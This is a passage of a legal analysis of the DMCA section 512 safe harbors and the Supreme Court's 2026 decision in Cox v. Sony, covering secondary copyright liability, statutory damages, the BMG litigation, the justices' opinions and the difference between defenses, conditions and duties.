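# DMCA safe harbors as defenses, not duties, after Cox v. Sony

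## Copyright liability for other people's infringement and the 1998 safe harbors

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 United States statute, contains four safe harbors for online providers. They bar money damages against providers that meet set conditions and limit court orders against them. The safe harbors are in section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, the title that contains the Copyright Act. They deal mainly with infringement by a provider's users, such as a subscriber who downloads pirated films over a home connection or a user who uploads someone else's song to a video site.

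In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, in which record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' file-sharing. The Court held that Cox was not liable merely because it kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing, and added that the safe harbors create only defenses from liability. A month later Philip Corwin argued on the website CircleID that the ruling leaves the safe harbor with no practical effect. The practical effect of a defense depends on the claims it can defeat, so any test of Corwin's argument has to begin with those claims and the sums copyright owners can recover on them.

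### Three kinds of infringement

Direct infringement means doing the unlawful copying, distribution or performance oneself. The Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, make new works based on it, distribute copies to the public, perform it publicly and display it publicly. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a statutory excuse such as fair use infringes. The owner does not have to prove knowledge or intent. A person who downloads a copyrighted song from strangers on a file-sharing network makes a copy of it, and is a direct infringer even if he thinks the download is legal.

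Vicarious infringement is liability for infringement by someone whom the defendant had the right and ability to supervise, and in whose infringement the defendant had a direct financial interest. The defendant need not know of the infringement. The usual teaching example is a 1963 case about H. L. Green, which owned 23 chain stores and let another firm run their record counters. That firm sold bootleg records. The appeals court held Green liable, although Green had not known that the records were pirated, because it had kept the right to supervise the counters and took 10 or 12 percent of their gross receipts. Courts have not held landlords liable where they charged an infringing tenant a fixed rent and took no part in the infringement.

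Contributory infringement is liability for helping another person infringe, whether or not the defendant controls or profits from the infringement. Since *Cox*, the claim requires intent, which a copyright owner can show by proving either inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Inducement means actively encouraging others to infringe, through advertising or other specific acts, as when a company promotes its software as the place to get chart hits for free. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

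Lawyers call vicarious and contributory infringement secondary liability because both depend on someone else's direct infringement. If the users did not infringe, the claim against the provider fails. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Opinion of the Majority in Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the copyright owners who sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder had to prove both that Betamax users had infringed and that Sony should be held responsible.

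### Rules that judges made

Congress defined copyright's exclusive rights in detail but left secondary liability almost entirely to the courts. Justice Stevens observed in the Betamax opinion that the Copyright Act "does not expressly render anyone liable for infringement committed by another." Under the Patent Act, by contrast, anyone who actively induces infringement, or who knowingly sells a component especially made for infringing use, is liable as an infringer. The Duke Law (2014) casebook on intellectual property describes the copyright doctrine as entirely the work of judges.

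That description needs a small correction, because Congress knew the doctrines and wanted to keep them when it passed the 1976 Copyright Act. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points to the House committee report on the Act. The Act gives copyright owners the right "to do and to authorize" the five activities, and the committee said it chose the words "to authorize" to avoid any question about the liability of contributory infringers. The committee also rejected an amendment that would have exempted venue owners from liability for infringing performances by independent contractors. But Congress did not write down the doctrines' elements, which is why courts have been able to widen and narrow them since.

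For half a century the leading formulation came from *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* (1971), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Columbia Artists managed concert performers and set up hundreds of local associations in towns too small for a commercial promoter. It helped the associations budget and sell memberships, and printed and sold them the concert programs. At one association's concert, in Port Washington in January 1965, its artists performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" without a license. Columbia Artists knew in advance what its artists would play and deliberately did not try to clear the rights, on the theory that any infringement was somebody else's.

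The court held Columbia Artists liable on both theories. It was a vicarious infringer because it was in a position to police its artists and drew substantial income from them, even though it had no formal power over them or over the association. It was also a contributory infringer, which the court defined as someone who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes to" another's infringement. Lower courts repeated that test for decades. The judges took it from the general law of civil wrongs, under which someone who knowingly furthers a wrongful act shares liability with the person who commits it. They cited an earlier case in which an advertising agency, a radio station and a packing firm could each be liable, though none had copied anything, if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was helping to sell bootleg records.

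The phrase "materially contributes" is broad. Almost any supplier contributes something to what its customers do, and if knowledge is the only other element, a supplier that learns of infringement must stop supplying or risk liability. In the Betamax case, Universal and Disney argued that Sony was liable because it sold video recorders to the public knowing that some buyers would tape copyrighted programs. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law about ordinary articles of commerce and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

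The Betamax had such uses. Most owners recorded a program to watch it once at a later time, and many producers had no objection. Representatives of the big sports leagues testified to that effect, as did Fred Rogers, the children's television host. The Court also held that this kind of home recording was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. It stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the time of sale. An internet company, however, deals with its customers every day and can cut them off. The Betamax opinion did not settle what such a company must do once it learns that a particular customer is infringing.

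Lower courts filled the gap with the *Gershwin* test. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled on Napster, whose central index let users find and copy music files on one another's computers. The court held that Napster could be liable for contributory infringement to the extent that it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available through its system, and failed to act. In a 2007 case against Amazon, the same court said that an operator with actual knowledge of specific infringing material is liable if it could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage but continues to provide access. Ochoa notes that the liability rule was by then converging with the conditions that Congress had set for hosting providers in section 512.

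The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast, having learned from Napster's fate, gave away file-sharing software that worked without a central index, so they could not see which files users copied. But they knew in general that users were infringing copyrights. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, reports that users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and that a statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit had nevertheless ruled for the companies, reasoning that the software had lawful uses and that the companies lacked specific knowledge of infringement at a time when they could act on it.

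All nine justices thought this a misreading of Betamax. The 1984 rule, Justice Souter wrote, stops a court from presuming guilty intent merely because a company distributes a product with lawful uses, but it lets the court consider direct evidence of intent, which was ample here. StreamCast had drafted advertisements asking Napster's users what they would do when the courts shut Napster down. Both companies earned their money from advertising, so heavier use meant more revenue, and heavy use meant infringement. Neither had tried to filter copyrighted files. The Court held that a company that distributes a product in order to encourage infringement, and shows that aim by its words or acts, is liable for the resulting infringements, whatever lawful uses the product may have. Neither a failure to filter nor knowledge of infringement would have been enough by itself. The justices vacated the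 ruling in Grokster's favor and returned the case to the lower courts, without finding Grokster liable themselves.

*Grokster* did not overturn the *Gershwin* test. Justice Souter cited the 1971 decision with apparent approval and wrote that Betamax had not displaced other theories of secondary liability. Appeals courts kept applying the test, which required knowledge plus material contribution, for another two decades, until *Cox* limited contributory infringement to inducement and services tailored to infringement.

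### The price of losing

These doctrines worried providers more because, in most cases, copyright owners do not have to prove their losses. A successful owner can instead choose statutory damages, an award for each infringed work within a range that Congress has fixed. Section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025) puts the ordinary range at $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just," and lets a court award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. Sprigman (2022) notes that an award can fall to $200 per work for an innocent infringer. A direct infringer who had no reason to know that the copying was unlawful is therefore still liable, though the award may be smaller.

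Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for letting plaintiffs elect statutory damages at any time before final judgment, and complain that the law gives little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. The uncertainty is tolerable for a single song, for which the trial court in *Gershwin*, working under an older statute, awarded $250. It is harder to tolerate when a court multiplies the figure by the number of works, because an online provider can have millions of users and not know how many works they are copying.

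The *Cox* litigation shows how large statutory damages can be. The record companies sued over 10,017 works, which exposed Cox to about $7.5 million at the statutory minimum, about $300 million at the ordinary maximum, and about $1.5 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. The jury found willfulness and awarded a little under $100,000 per work, for a total of $1 billion. The verdict did not survive on appeal, but a company deciding in advance how much to spend on avoiding such a suit would have had to consider possible damages that varied by a factor of 200. Protection from damages was therefore worth a good deal to providers even when they thought they would probably win. Congress also feared "crippling financial liability" in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*.

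### What section 512 covers

Section 512 applies to four activities rather than to types of company. Section 512(a) covers transmitting material, routing it or providing connections for it, including the temporary copies a network makes in the process. This provision applies to an access provider such as Cox. Section 512(b) covers caching, the temporary storage of material from someone else's site so that later visitors can reach it faster. Section 512(c) covers hosting, the storage of material at a user's direction, as a video site or web host does. Section 512(d) covers linking through a search engine, directory or hyperlink.

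Under section 512(n), a court judges each of a provider's activities separately, by the conditions that apply to that activity. A cable company that sells internet access and also stores its customers' web pages acts as both an access provider and a hosting provider. It can lose protection for the web pages while keeping it for the connection.

A provider that qualifies is not liable for "monetary relief," which Congress defined to include damages, costs, attorneys' fees and any other payment of money. The damages range in section 504 therefore does not apply, though courts keep a limited power to issue injunctions. The protection covers "infringement of copyright by reason of" the listed activity, which does not distinguish direct infringement from the two secondary kinds. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*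 (2026), describes the safe harbors as protection from secondary liability, which is how they are commonly used, but the text is broader.

### The conditions

The safe harbor conditions are more demanding for providers that are more closely involved with the material. An access provider must act as a neutral carrier. Someone else must start the transmission, and the process must be automatic, with the provider choosing neither the material nor the recipients. The provider may not alter the content, and any copy made in transit must be inaccessible to outsiders and kept no longer than the transmission reasonably requires. Ordinary internet service easily meets these conditions.

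A provider that caches must likewise leave the material unaltered and store it by an automatic process. If the site the material came from updates its pages on a schedule, charges a fee, requires a password or collects data about its visitors, the cached copy generally has to work the same way.

The safe harbors for hosting and linking have different conditions, based on what the provider knows and earns. The provider must not have actual knowledge of the infringement or be aware of facts that make it apparent ("red flag" knowledge). If it acquires either kind of knowledge, it keeps its protection by acting quickly to remove the material or disable access to it. It must also not receive a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. This last condition closely resembles the definition of vicarious infringement, but courts read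 it more narrowly. Ochoa explains that they require "something more" than the ability to take material down, since every hosting provider needs that ability to meet the other conditions.

| Condition | Carrying, 512(a) | Caching, 512(b) | Hosting, 512(c) | Linking, 512(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-infringer policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accommodating standard technical measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
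| Automatic process, content unaltered | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No copy open to outsiders or kept longer than transmission needs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Following the source site's rules on updating, access and visitor data | No | Yes | No | No |
| No knowledge of infringement, or quick removal after gaining it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No direct financial benefit from infringement the provider can control | No | No | Yes | Yes |
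| Notice and takedown | No | Only if the source site has removed the material or a court has ordered its removal | Yes | Yes |
| Designated agent for notices | No | Not listed separately | Yes | Not listed separately |

The first two rows come from section 512(i), which governs all four safe harbors. Standard technical measures are tools for identifying or protecting copyrighted works. Copyright owners and providers must have developed these tools by broad consensus in an open process, and the tools must be available to anyone on reasonable terms. A provider must accommodate and not interfere with them.

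The repeat-infringer policy has mattered far more in court. A provider must adopt a policy of ending the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances," tell its subscribers about it, and reasonably implement it. Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances," set a number of strikes, or specify whether an accusation is enough to make someone an infringer. This gives providers some discretion, but a provider that misjudges what the law requires loses the whole safe harbor.

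Notice and takedown is the best-known part of section 512. The copyright owner sends a signed notice to the agent the provider has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies the work and the infringing material, with enough information to find the material, and gives the owner's contact details. The sender also states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and affirms that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner. To keep its protection, a hosting provider must then remove the material expeditiously. If a notice falls substantially short of the notice requirements, a court generally may not treat it as evidence that the provider knew of the infringement.

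A hosting provider that removes material after a notice must take reasonable steps to tell the user who posted it promptly if the provider also wants protection against that user's claims. The user can send a counter-notice, and the provider then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. Providers that cache or link act on the same form of notice. Only the hosting provision makes having a designated agent an explicit condition of protection, but a valid notice must be addressed to one, so caching and linking providers also need an agent in practice if they want the notice system to work.

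None of this applies to access providers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* is too broad when it describes the bargain for all four kinds of provider as protection in exchange for help in expeditiously removing infringing content. Section 512(a) has no takedown condition because, as Ochoa explains, by the time an access provider hears of an infringing download, the data has passed through its network and nothing is left on its machines to take down. Section 512(a) also has no knowledge condition, so an access provider can know that a particular household is sharing films and still qualify. The only condition for access providers in section 512 that bears directly on infringing customers is the repeat-infringer policy, which is why record companies and access providers have long fought about terminating accounts.

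### No monitoring, and no penalty for falling outside

Two short subsections limit what courts can infer from these conditions. The first, section 512(m), bars courts from reading section 512 to make protection depend on a provider "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity," except where the monitoring is part of a standard technical measure. A provider can therefore wait for infringement to come to its attention. Protection also doesn't depend on a provider accessing or removing material where another law forbids it.

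Courts have used section 512(m) to interpret the knowledge condition for hosting providers. In lawsuits against YouTube and against the backers of the video site Veoh, two appeals courts held that a provider loses protection only if it knows or is aware of specific infringing items. A general awareness that the site hosts a lot of pirated material is not enough, because a provider that had to act on it would have to search for the infringing items.

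Under the other subsection, section 512(l), if a provider's conduct fails "to qualify for limitation of liability under this section," that failure "shall not bear adversely upon the consideration of a defense" that the conduct is not infringing, or of "any other defense." Suppose a small web host never designates an agent, and a photographer sues it over a picture that a customer posted. The host cannot use section 512(c), but the photographer must still prove direct, contributory or vicarious infringement under the ordinary rules. The host can still argue that the customer's use was fair, or that it never meant to help anyone infringe, and its failure to designate an agent is not evidence against it on either point. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) describes the safe harbors on this basis as a floor that protects providers that meet the conditions and leaves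 the liability of other providers to the common law.

In 2018 an appeals court ruled that Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had not reasonably implemented a repeat-infringer policy. Under section 512(l), Cox could still argue that it had not infringed at all, and it won on that argument in the Supreme Court.

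## What the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony

### Notices, strikes and terminations

Cox sells internet, telephone and cable television service to about 6 million homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014, the period covered by the lawsuit, some of its subscribers traded music over BitTorrent and similar systems, which let users copy files directly from one another. The record labels' trade association hired MarkMonitor to find them. MarkMonitor's software could detect when someone shared a copyrighted song and trace it to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Only the internet provider could match that number to an account, so MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years.

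Even Cox could not tell who had done the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that a household, coffee shop or college dormitory usually has one IP address for everyone in it. Cox could therefore use a notice to identify a coffee shop, but not the customer who had done the copying.

Cox had a 13-strike policy. It did nothing about the first notice on an account and sent a warning after the second. If notices kept coming, it cut off the connection until the subscriber responded to the warning, and later until the subscriber phoned and heard a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could end the account.

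Cox rarely terminated subscribers for infringement. The Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), which the Supreme Court later reversed, describes how Cox limited these terminations. Cox accepted no more than 600 notices a day from the labels' association, limited how many accounts it suspended each day, and reset a subscriber's strike count after terminating and reinstating the account. Over the two years at issue, it terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy, which banned infringement among other things, and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In one internal message, an employee predicted that a customer would "likely fail again" but favored giving him another chance, noting that he paid $317.63 a month.

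Cox responded in its brief that, by its own figures, its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement it was told about. If so, few subscribers would have reached a thirteenth strike. The Supreme Court reported both accounts but did not choose between them, because the choice did not affect the outcome under its test.

### How Cox lost the safe harbor

Another music company, the publisher BMG Rights Management, had sued Cox first, in 2014. According to Seiver (2018), BMG alleged that Cox had blocked and ignored 1.8 million notices from BMG's agent, Rightscorp. A jury found Cox liable for willful contributory infringement, and the trial court entered judgment for $25 million. Cox appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The court ruled in *BMG v. Cox* on February 1, 2018.

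The first issue was the repeat-infringer policy that access providers must have to qualify for their safe harbor. Cox argued that "repeat infringers" meant only people whom a court had found to infringe. The Fourth Circuit rejected that reading, according to Venable's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies That “Repeat Infringers” In DMCA Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). Under Cox's reading, an access provider could have kept its protection while terminating almost nobody, because copyright owners rarely take individual subscribers to judgment.

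Cox also argued that it had no duty to terminate subscribers unless it actually knew they were infringing. This argument failed on the facts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), for much of the period Cox later reactivated every account it terminated, so its knowledge about any one subscriber could hardly have mattered. Internal emails showed that it did this to keep collecting subscribers' fees.

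Stanford CIS (2018) points out that the court did not criticize Cox's generous 13-strike policy and stressed that providers need flexibility in designing a policy. Cox lost the safe harbor because it did not carry out its own policy. A provider with an equally lenient policy might have qualified by following it.

The same ruling overturned the $25 million judgment against Cox. The trial judge had told jurors that they could find contributory infringement based on negligence, but the Fourth Circuit held that negligence was not enough and ordered a new trial. Cox lost its safe harbor but escaped the judgment because safe harbor eligibility and liability for infringement are separate legal questions.

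For the retrial, the Fourth Circuit set a knowledge standard. Cox would have the necessary intent if it knew that infringement was "substantially certain" to result from its continuing to serve particular subscribers, but general awareness that some subscribers infringe would not make it liable. The judges compared such continued service to leasing a video recorder to a customer who is practically certain to use it for infringement. That standard governed the next, much larger lawsuit.

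### A billion-dollar verdict and an order for a new trial

In 2018, Sony Music Entertainment and dozens of other record companies and music publishers sued Cox in federal court in Alexandria, Virginia. Their claims fell within the period for which Cox had lost the safe harbor in *BMG*, so Cox could not use that defense. Before trial, the judge ruled that the MarkMonitor notices proved Cox's knowledge of infringement as a matter of law. The plaintiffs limited their case to subscribers about whom Cox had received at least three notices.

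After a 12-day trial in 2019, the jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works, and found the infringement willful. It awarded $99,830.29 per work:

$99,830.29 × 10,017 = $1,000,000,014.93

The per-work figure is $1 billion divided by 10,017, rounded to the cent, which suggests that the jurors settled on the total first. The per-work figure is about two thirds of the maximum for willful infringement and more than three times the ordinary maximum.

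Cox never had to pay the $1 billion award. In February 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement but reversed the finding of vicarious infringement, because Cox had not profited directly from its subscribers' copying. The jury had awarded a single sum for both, and the trial judge had told jurors to consider, among other things, the profits Cox earned because of the infringement. The appeals court could not be reasonably certain that the jury would have awarded the same sum without the mistaken finding, so it vacated the whole award and ordered a new trial on damages alone.

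The Fourth Circuit had already thrown out the one-billion-dollar award before the Supreme Court ruled, as Stohr (2026) correctly reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. Some commentary on the Supreme Court's decision misses this. Greenspon and Nigri (2026), in *Supreme Court Raises the Bar for Holding Internet Service Providers Responsible*, write that the justices reversed a one-billion-dollar verdict which the appeals court had "largely upheld." The headline of Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* gives the same impression. The law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reverses Cox Communications Copyright Infringement Liability Ruling* (2026) makes a related mistake by describing the Fourth Circuit as having held Cox vicariously liable.

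By March 2026, the billion-dollar judgment against Cox was no longer in place. Cox still faced a finding of willful contributory infringement and a second jury, which it had warned could award as much as $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

The finding of contributory infringement rested on knowledge. The Fourth Circuit held that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable in itself. It gave the example of lending a friend a hammer, which is innocent unless you know he will use it to break into a cash machine, in which case you are aiding a theft. Cox argued on appeal that a notice about a subscriber's past download did not prove that Cox knew the same subscriber would infringe again. The court thought a jury could properly have considered that argument, but refused to hear it because Cox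 had not raised it in the trial court.

Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case. On June 30, 2025, the Court denied Sony's petition, which concerned vicarious liability, and granted Cox's, as the federal government had recommended. It heard argument on December 1, 2025, with a government lawyer supporting Cox, and decided the case on March 25, 2026.

### Intent, and the two ways to show it

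All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for a majority of seven, set out a narrower test. A service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it.

Justice Thomas began by noting that the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability. Congress, he wrote, ordinarily provides for such liability explicitly when it wants it. The Court's precedents had still recognized some forms of it in copyright, and the majority was "loath to expand such liability beyond those precedents." It found two forms in them: inducement, from *Grokster*, and tailoring, from the Betamax case. Justice Thomas added that the Patent Act has a provision for each.

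He also cited three precedents to support the rule that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. The oldest is a 1911 case about an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur*, where the Court said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans is not enough. The others are Betamax, where the Court ruled that Sony could not be held liable just because it should have known that some buyers would copy unlawfully, and a footnote in *Grokster* about companies that merely fail to prevent infringement.

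These precedents support the majority less firmly than its opinion implies. The *Ben-Hur* remark comes closest, since it deals with a seller who knows what a particular buyer intends, but it was an aside about liquor sales in a case that the film company lost. In the Betamax case, Sony did not know which of its customers would infringe. The *Grokster* footnote applies only where there is no other evidence of intent. The Fourth Circuit quoted that qualification, but Justice Thomas left it out. None of the three cases involved a supplier that received repeated notices about a particular customer and kept supplying that customer. Ochoa likewise faults the majority for not addressing the difference between selling a product once and providing a continuing service.

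Ochoa also traces the list of two ways to prove contributory infringement to Justice Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster*, which only three justices signed. Ginsburg did not suggest that there were no other ways, and she did not use the word "tailored." The *Cox* majority added the word "only." It also did not discuss the *Gershwin* test, although its own test rules that test out.

The Supreme Court applied this test to Cox in two short paragraphs. It found no inducement, because Sony had offered no evidence that Cox promoted or marketed its service for infringement, and Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and terminating some accounts. It also found that the service was not tailored to infringement, because people use internet access for many purposes other than copying music. The Fourth Circuit had not suggested otherwise on either point. It had relied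 entirely on Cox's knowledge, and the Supreme Court held that this expanded liability beyond its precedents.

The warnings counted in Cox's favor, but the test does not require them. Under the majority's definition, even a provider that sends no warnings induces infringement only if it does something to encourage it. The 32 terminations and the emails about revenue therefore did not affect the outcome. They showed that Cox cared more about its fees than about the labels' copyrights, but not that it wanted its subscribers to infringe.

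### Eight sentences on the DMCA

Sony also made an argument based on the safe harbor. The Court answered it in eight sentences, which are the source of the idea that the safe harbors are defenses and not duties.

Justice Thomas recounts Sony's claim that the DMCA safe harbor "would have no effect" if internet providers are not liable for serving known infringers. He describes the safe harbor as protecting providers that terminate repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances," which is shorthand for the repeat-infringer policy. In Sony's view, Congress must have passed the DMCA presuming that providers could be liable in cases like this one.

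Justice Thomas replies that "Sony overreads the DMCA." He notes that the statute does not expressly make providers liable for serving known infringers, and that Sony does not contend otherwise. His main point is that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability for such providers." He also cites section 512(l), under which a provider's failure to meet the safe harbor's conditions "shall not bear adversely upon" its defense that its conduct is not infringing.

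Justice Thomas's reply is narrower than it may look. He shows that the DMCA does not itself impose liability for serving known infringers, but he acknowledges that Sony never argued that it did. Sony's argument was about what Congress assumed when it wrote the defense, and the passage's only response to that argument is the word "overreads."

Section 512(l) prevented Sony from using the *BMG* ruling as evidence that Cox had infringed, but it does not define how far contributory infringement extends. The Fourth Circuit had cited it in 2024, in a footnote explaining that Cox could still raise every other available argument, and had then held Cox liable under the ordinary rules. The Supreme Court read section 512(l) the same way but disagreed with the Fourth Circuit about what the ordinary rules were.

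Accounts of the decision often paraphrase the passage as a ruling that the DMCA imposes no affirmative obligations on providers. For example, jjtpesq writes in *Cox v. Sony* that the safe harbors "remain defenses, not duties." The passage does not use the words "duty" or "obligation." The Court wrote about the liability of one kind of provider, the kind that serves known infringers. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* stays closer to the text by quoting the sentence about new defenses.

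The paraphrase is a fair description of the safe harbors, and it was fair before *Cox*. EFF's *Copyright* cites a 2007 appeals court decision holding that the safe harbors limit liability without affecting whether a provider is liable, and concludes that compliance is optional. It also quotes the Senate committee's statement that a provider which falls outside them keeps "all of the defenses available to it under current law." But the paraphrase is too broad as a description of the whole DMCA. The act also contains prohibitions, such as the ban on breaking digital locks, which the Court had no reason to consider.

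### Justice Sotomayor's route to the same result

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox had neither induced infringement nor sold a service tailored to it, but she did not accept that these were the only grounds for secondary liability. The Court had held in the Betamax case that the Copyright Act allows secondary liability even though the Act does not mention it, and had explained in *Grokster* that Betamax did not rule out other "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law." She wrote that the majority ignored that language and that its rule made the safe harbor obsolete.

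She would have applied the common-law rule of aiding and abetting, which the Court had recently considered twice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack by ISIS merely because ISIS used their platforms. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers whose weapons reached drug cartels through distributors and rogue dealers. Under both decisions, defendants are liable for aiding and abetting only if they took part in the wrong in order to help it succeed.

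Under this rule a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. The law treats someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain as if he had wanted it. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it can be liable for the shooting, even if he would have preferred that nobody be hurt. The Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Cox, had reasoned the same way about the hammer, so up to this point Sotomayor was closer to that court than to the majority that ruled for Cox.

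She disagreed with the Fourth Circuit about what Cox knew. The notices identified connections, not people. After three notices about a family home, she wrote, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use that connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household it was, or whether it was a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about who was infringing on connections that served hundreds or thousands of people, such as those in university housing, hospitals and military bases, or those it sold to smaller regional internet providers. Without knowing who the infringers were, Cox could not have intended to help them. At most it had been indifferent, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

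This is the most debatable step in her opinion. If Cox knew that a particular connection would almost certainly be used for more infringement, it is not obvious why liability should also require knowing which person would infringe. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a quarreling household is not clearly innocent because he does not know who will fire it. Justice Sotomayor relied on *Smith & Wesson*, where the manufacturers' ignorance of which dealers were supplying the cartels counted heavily against Mexico. But independent distributors stood between those manufacturers and the dealers, whereas Cox dealt directly with the household and could disconnect it. Her stronger point may be that internet access is an ordinary service with mostly lawful uses, sold to everyone on the same terms.

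Justice Sotomayor and the majority disagree about providers that know of infringement but don't encourage it. She imagines a customer who tells a store that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off over years of piracy. The majority's rule lets the provider sell him one without risking liability, but under hers a jury might find that the provider intended to help him infringe, because it knows who he is and what he plans to do. Mann calls the disagreement among the justices narrow and describes her as leaving room for liability where a provider takes affirmative steps to encourage infringement. That understates the difference, since the majority already counts encouragement as inducement.

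### What the Court left undecided

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit for proceedings consistent with its opinion. With both theories of secondary liability gone, no basis remained for the retrial on damages. Several legal questions survive the case:

- Vicarious liability. Sony had asked whether a defendant must profit from the infringement itself or only from the business in which it occurs. Declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the Fourth Circuit's decision in favor of Cox stands in that circuit and does not bind the other appeals courts.
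- Willfulness. Cox's petition also asked whether knowing about someone else's infringement is enough to make a defendant's own infringement willful. The Court did not answer. Ochoa infers that knowledge would not be enough for a contributory infringer, since it is no longer enough for liability.
- The meaning of the safe harbor's conditions. A footnote records that *BMG* had closed the safe harbor to Cox, and the justices did not review that ruling. They said nothing about who counts as a repeat infringer or when termination is appropriate.
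- The number of works. Cox had argued that the songs on one album should count as a single work for statutory damages, as should a recording and the composition it contains. The Supreme Court had no reason to reach the point.
- Trademark law. The Court's own 1982 test for contributory trademark infringement covers a supplier that continues to serve someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa notes that this is nearly the rule the Court has just rejected for copyright, and expects defendants to challenge it.
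- Hosting providers. Justice Thomas wrote of "the provider of a service," which includes a video site as easily as a cable company. But every fact before him concerned internet access, and he did not discuss a host that leaves a particular file online after learning that it infringes.

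## Defense, condition, incentive and duty told apart

The law firm Mintz (2026) summarizes the Supreme Court's view of the safe harbors as "conditional defenses, not affirmative bases for liability." Other commentators write of requirements, obligations and incentives, often interchangeably, although these words describe different legal positions. To tell them apart, one can ask what happens to a provider that does nothing, who can sue it, and for what.

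### Four notions and a test for each

A duty is something a provider must do whether or not it wants anything in return. A provider that fails to do it has broken the law, and the person the duty protects, or the government, can take the provider to court for that failure alone.

A condition is something a provider must do to gain a legal benefit. The only penalty for not meeting it is going without the benefit. Nobody can sue the provider for that failure, though someone may sue it over something else, and it will then lack the protection the benefit would have given.

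Section 512 provides affirmative defenses, which are reasons a defendant need not pay even if the plaintiff proves every element of the claim. Such a defense matters only after someone has sued, and the defendant has to raise it. Lacking the defense is not itself grounds for suing a provider.

An incentive is the difference between what a provider expects to lose by one course of action and what it expects to lose by another. It is not a legal rule, so a provider that ignores it may lose money but wrongs nobody by doing so.

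Home insurance has the same structure. A theft policy might pay only if the householder locked the doors. A householder who leaves them unlocked breaks no law, and the insurer cannot sue him, but it can refuse to pay after a burglary. Locking the doors is a condition of the cover, and the risk of burglary is the incentive to meet it. If burglaries in the area stopped, the incentive would disappear, but the condition would remain in the policy. A building code that requires smoke alarms imposes a duty, because an inspector can fine the householder even if the house never catches fire.

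The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1998 took a similar view of section 512. It wrote in *Senate Report 105-190* that the new law "preserves strong incentives" for providers and copyright owners to cooperate, and that the limits on liability apply if a provider is "found to be liable under existing principles of law." The incentive therefore comes from liability rules outside section 512, and it grows or shrinks as courts change those rules.

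Section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets libraries and archives make certain copies without permission, is another provision of this type. According to *Observations on Cox v. Sony*, plaintiffs in at least two cases, against HathiTrust and the Internet Archive, argued that a library whose copying falls outside section 108 must be infringing. The argument fails because a rule that only removes liability cannot make anyone liable who would not be liable without it.

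### How the defense works in a lawsuit

A copyright plaintiff must first prove that it owns the copyright and that someone infringed it. If it is suing a provider over what users did, it must also prove facts that make the provider liable for their infringement, such as that the provider induced it. If the plaintiff fails to prove any of this, the provider wins without invoking the safe harbor.

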